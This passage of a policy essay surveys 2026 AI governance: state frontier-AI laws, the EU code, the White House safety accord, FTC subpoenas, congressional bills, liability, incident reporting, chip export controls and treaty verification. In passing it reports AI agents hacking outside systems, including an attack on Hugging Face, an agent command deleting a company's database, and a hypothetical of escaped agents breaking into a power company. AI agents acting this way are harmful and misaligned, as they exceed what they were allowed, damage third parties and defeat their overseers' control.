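New York's version is stronger in some ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large privately held developers must also tell the office who owns 5% or more of them. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The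 same company could face a fine of $600 million under the EU's law.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. Developers who follow the code must also look for other large risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These could in principle include concentrated power, but developers would have to identify that risk themselves.

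California's and New York's laws cover less. Both define a catastrophe as a single incident, so they leave out slow harms such as lost wages. They also leave out 100 separate accidents that cost $20 million each, even though the total is $2 billion. Both states exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's law doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. None of the three laws would have settled the dispute over whether the US military could use Claude for mass surveillance.

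### Washington's informal controls

Without a licensing law, the US government delayed the release of an AI model in June 2026. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that officials had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. An executive order had invited companies to voluntarily submit models for review.

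This was fast and applied to two close rivals at once, so neither could gain much from the other's delay. But informal approval gives a company little protection if officials favour its competitors.

On 29 September the administration chose self-regulation for the industry as a whole. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

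1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't prevent this kind of failure if managers are free to ignore it. The board committee could help if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

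In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January and will "aim" to hold a board review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. So it will be much easier to tell whether each company has hired an auditor than whether the audit was any good.

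A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force has also commissioned a report that covers cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models, but not jobs or concentrated power.

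Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), helps lead the task force, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In its own inquiry, the FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in October.

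The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could punish a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have. That would make safety promises more reliable. But this power is poorly suited to deciding how safe a model should be, and a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

A lawsuit filed on 12 November goes much further. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the companies' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

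A court order would stop five rivals at once, so each would give up far less than if it stopped alone. But the order wouldn't apply to developers in China, and a judge would have to decide a technical question on which experts disagree. Executives could also learn from the case to say less about danger in public.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has tried and failed to turn voluntary checks into duties. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Mark Warner then tried to pass a bill on mandatory safety reviews, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026,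 *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Three newer bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to test models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
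- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and set standards for models that companies use internally as well as those they release. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

The SAFE AI Act is suited to the risks that remain after developers have done what they can. It would bind careless companies, and its speed limit would cover rivals who refuse to join a voluntary slowdown. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, by which time open-weight models would probably be well past the best closed models of early 2027.

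### Liability, insurance and accident reports

Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and removes a 1% chance of a $300 million accident. It prevents $3 million in damage on average, but if outsiders bear the whole loss, the company saves $1 million by skipping it. If the company expects to pay for the damage, taking the precaution leaves it $2 million better off on average.

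Liability works less well if the company has only $50 million. It can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $500,000, which is less than the precaution costs. A law could require the company to buy insurance for the full $300 million. An insurer would then charge about $3 million more if the company skipped the precaution, so taking it would again save the company money.

Lawmakers still have to choose between two standards of liability. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed a safety law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. OpenAI might well have to pay for the Hugging Face attack under either standard, because it had several chances to stop the attack. The standards differ most when a careful developer's model does something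 nobody foresaw. Under the Act's stricter standard, the developer would still have to compensate the victim, which would give it a reason to look for dangers that a court wouldn't have expected it to find.

Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that liability isn't enough by itself. No company or insurer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that might not survive the disaster. Liability is better suited to harms such as deleted databases and medical errors.

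Insurers also need accident records to set prices, but other companies need them sooner, as the PocketOS case shows. On 13 April, a Railway customer lost data through the same command that deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April. A report filed within 72 hours would have arrived by 16 April, leaving Railway's other customers eight days to protect themselves. A report filed after 15 days would have arrived on 28 April, after the damage. Neither state law covers such an accident, because no frontier developer lost control of anything and nobody was hurt.

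Reports that nobody else can read would not have helped PocketOS either. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and publishes only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. Secrecy makes companies more willing to admit mistakes and keeps useful details from attackers. A compromise from American aviation would suit AI accidents. Pilots report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons.

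### Chips and the hotline with China

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Moonshot, one of these developers and the maker of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

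A longer gap would give defenders more time. By the earlier formula, good safeguards remove 32% of the two-year misuse risk when an open-weight model lags by eight months, twice the share they remove when it lags by four. The rule therefore addresses misuse risk that one developer's filters can't. Its effect depends on enforcement, which has been uneven. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

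Export controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. Blomquist and colleagues warn that powerful states acting without coordination may intensify the race. Amodei wants both export controls and talks with China. The two policies can coexist if the controls give China a reason to bargain, but China may respond by investing more in its own chips.

The talks produced one concrete step in September, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move. If escaped AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick, credible explanation over the hotline could prevent retaliation.

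A hotline helps only if the government making the call knows what happened. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack until four days after Hugging Face announced it. A hotline therefore depends on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own governments, and it does not limit what either country builds.

### What a verified limit would need

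A treaty to slow AI would have to let each side check that the other is complying. Many proposals start with computing power, because advanced chips are physical objects that few factories can make.

| What inspectors need | What exists |
|---|---|
| A limit that both sides can measure | Laws that define frontier models by training computation, but no agreed measure of AI-driven research |
| A count of advanced chips and their locations | Manufacturers' sales records, with gaps from smuggling |
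| A way to see what the chips are doing | Early experience with embedded evaluators at one cooperative developer |
| A way to find hidden data centres | Satellite images and signs of heavy power use, but no right to enter |
| A response to cheating | Export controls and the threat to resume, but no agreed judge |

Even a small gap in the chip count could hide a frontier training run. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and works at 40% of its capacity. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If a country has a million such chips, inspectors who lose track of 3% of them could miss the whole run. The gap they can tolerate shrinks as training methods improve. If a dangerous model came to need half as much computing, 1.5% of the chips would be enough to train it.

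Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency later gained broader rights of access in countries that agreed to them. AI inspectors would need similar rights from the start. They would also need to see enough of a developer's work to judge it, without passing its secrets to a rival.

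Verification can be useful even without a full treaty. The two governments could begin by declaring their largest data centres and letting inspectors confirm that a few of them are idle during a short joint pause. This would test the inspection methods before anyone's security depended on them, though it would not catch a hidden project.

Broader international bodies can share knowledge more easily than they can enforce rules. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, but neither the panel nor the UN as a whole can make the United States or China stop training a model. An agreement between those two governments would cover most frontier AI development. Other countries would still face the consequences, so they have a good claim to see the evidence and help write the standards.

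### Jobs, power and public trust

An American employer who pays a clerk $60,000 also owes 7.65% in payroll tax, for a total of $64,590. If an AI service costs $62,000, the employer saves money by switching, even though the AI costs more than the clerk's wage. A government could remove this incentive by taxing wages less and profits more, and tax authorities wouldn't need to know which developer's model replaced the clerk.

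Governments can also support people who lose income. In 2021 the United States expanded its tax credit for families with children and made other pandemic payments, and child poverty fell to a record low of 5.2% on a measure that counts such benefits. It rose to 12.4% in 2022, after the expanded credit ended. This is good evidence that a government can reduce hardship within a year, but weaker evidence that transfers can replace the influence people have through their work. Retraining has a mixed record, and seems to work best when it prepares people for jobs that local employers are already trying to fill.

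If one country raises taxes on AI profits, companies may report those profits elsewhere. More than 130 countries showed that broad coordination is possible when they agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Their later decision to exempt American multinationals from its main parts shows how much such agreements depend on the most powerful members.

Competition authorities could block a merger between a leading developer and a major chip supplier, or stop a cloud company from favouring its own models. The 1984 breakup of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, increased competition and lowered prices for long-distance calls. But splitting up a leading AI developer might intensify the race even as it reduces the company's power, since adding teams usually intensifies the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It would be safer to keep the company whole and limit what it may do with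 its models, for instance by requiring it to serve rivals' products on equal terms.

A competition authority can do little about a government that uses AI to strengthen its own control. Legislatures would have to set rules for surveillance and military use, and courts would have to be able to inspect classified systems. This is the most serious gap in the table, because the institutions that enforce other rules may be the ones using AI in this way.

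Election and media regulators can act against particular deceptions, whichever model produced them. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI voices. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. Holding telephone companies responsible is a good approach because they can block calls from people American police can't reach.

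There is little evidence yet that such penalties restore general trust. Some public bodies can avoid part of the problem by changing how they ask for opinions. The town council that receives thousands of AI-written letters about a forest could survey 500 randomly chosen residents instead. The result would usually be within about four or five percentage points of the true figure, and nobody could change it by sending more letters.

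### Objections to relying on governments

Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. California and New York both softened their bills, though this alone doesn't prove that companies were responsible. The $500 million revenue threshold is a partial answer to Ferguson's complaint that regulation protects incumbents, because most of the duties fall on large companies. Companies are more likely to capture the content of the rules, since they write the frameworks that the states then require them to follow. A regulator with its own technical staff would reduce that problem by writing the standards itself, if it could pay enough to keep those staff.

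Others fear giving the state more power. An official who approves customers one by one could reward allies or punish a company that criticises the government, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this concern more than theoretical. But the government used that power in June without a licensing law. A statute could require it to publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and accept appeals to a court. That would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, although a court may defer to them when they cite national security.

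The objection that governments are slow is harder to answer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the act takes effect 19 months later. SB 53 moved faster, from its first version in January 2025 to the governor's signature in September. Legislators can pass a general law early and let an agency update the details, as New York has done. Emergency powers can cover the first months, but they are the most open to abuse, so they should expire unless the legislature renews them.

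Finally, rules can delay benefits. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A two-month delay would lead to about 167,000 more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than about 0.002 percentage points. Someone who thinks careful development matters at all will probably consider that likely. But the delay would lose more lives than it saved if rivals abroad carried on and it removed no risk, which is a reason to put most of the effort into rules that reach every leading developer.

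Blomquist and colleagues add that safety requirements shouldn't prevent poorer countries from using AI to reduce poverty. A limit on training the next frontier model would leave today's models available to a clinic in Malawi, but a broad restriction on chips might not. Governments should therefore check who would lose access before they tighten chip restrictions.
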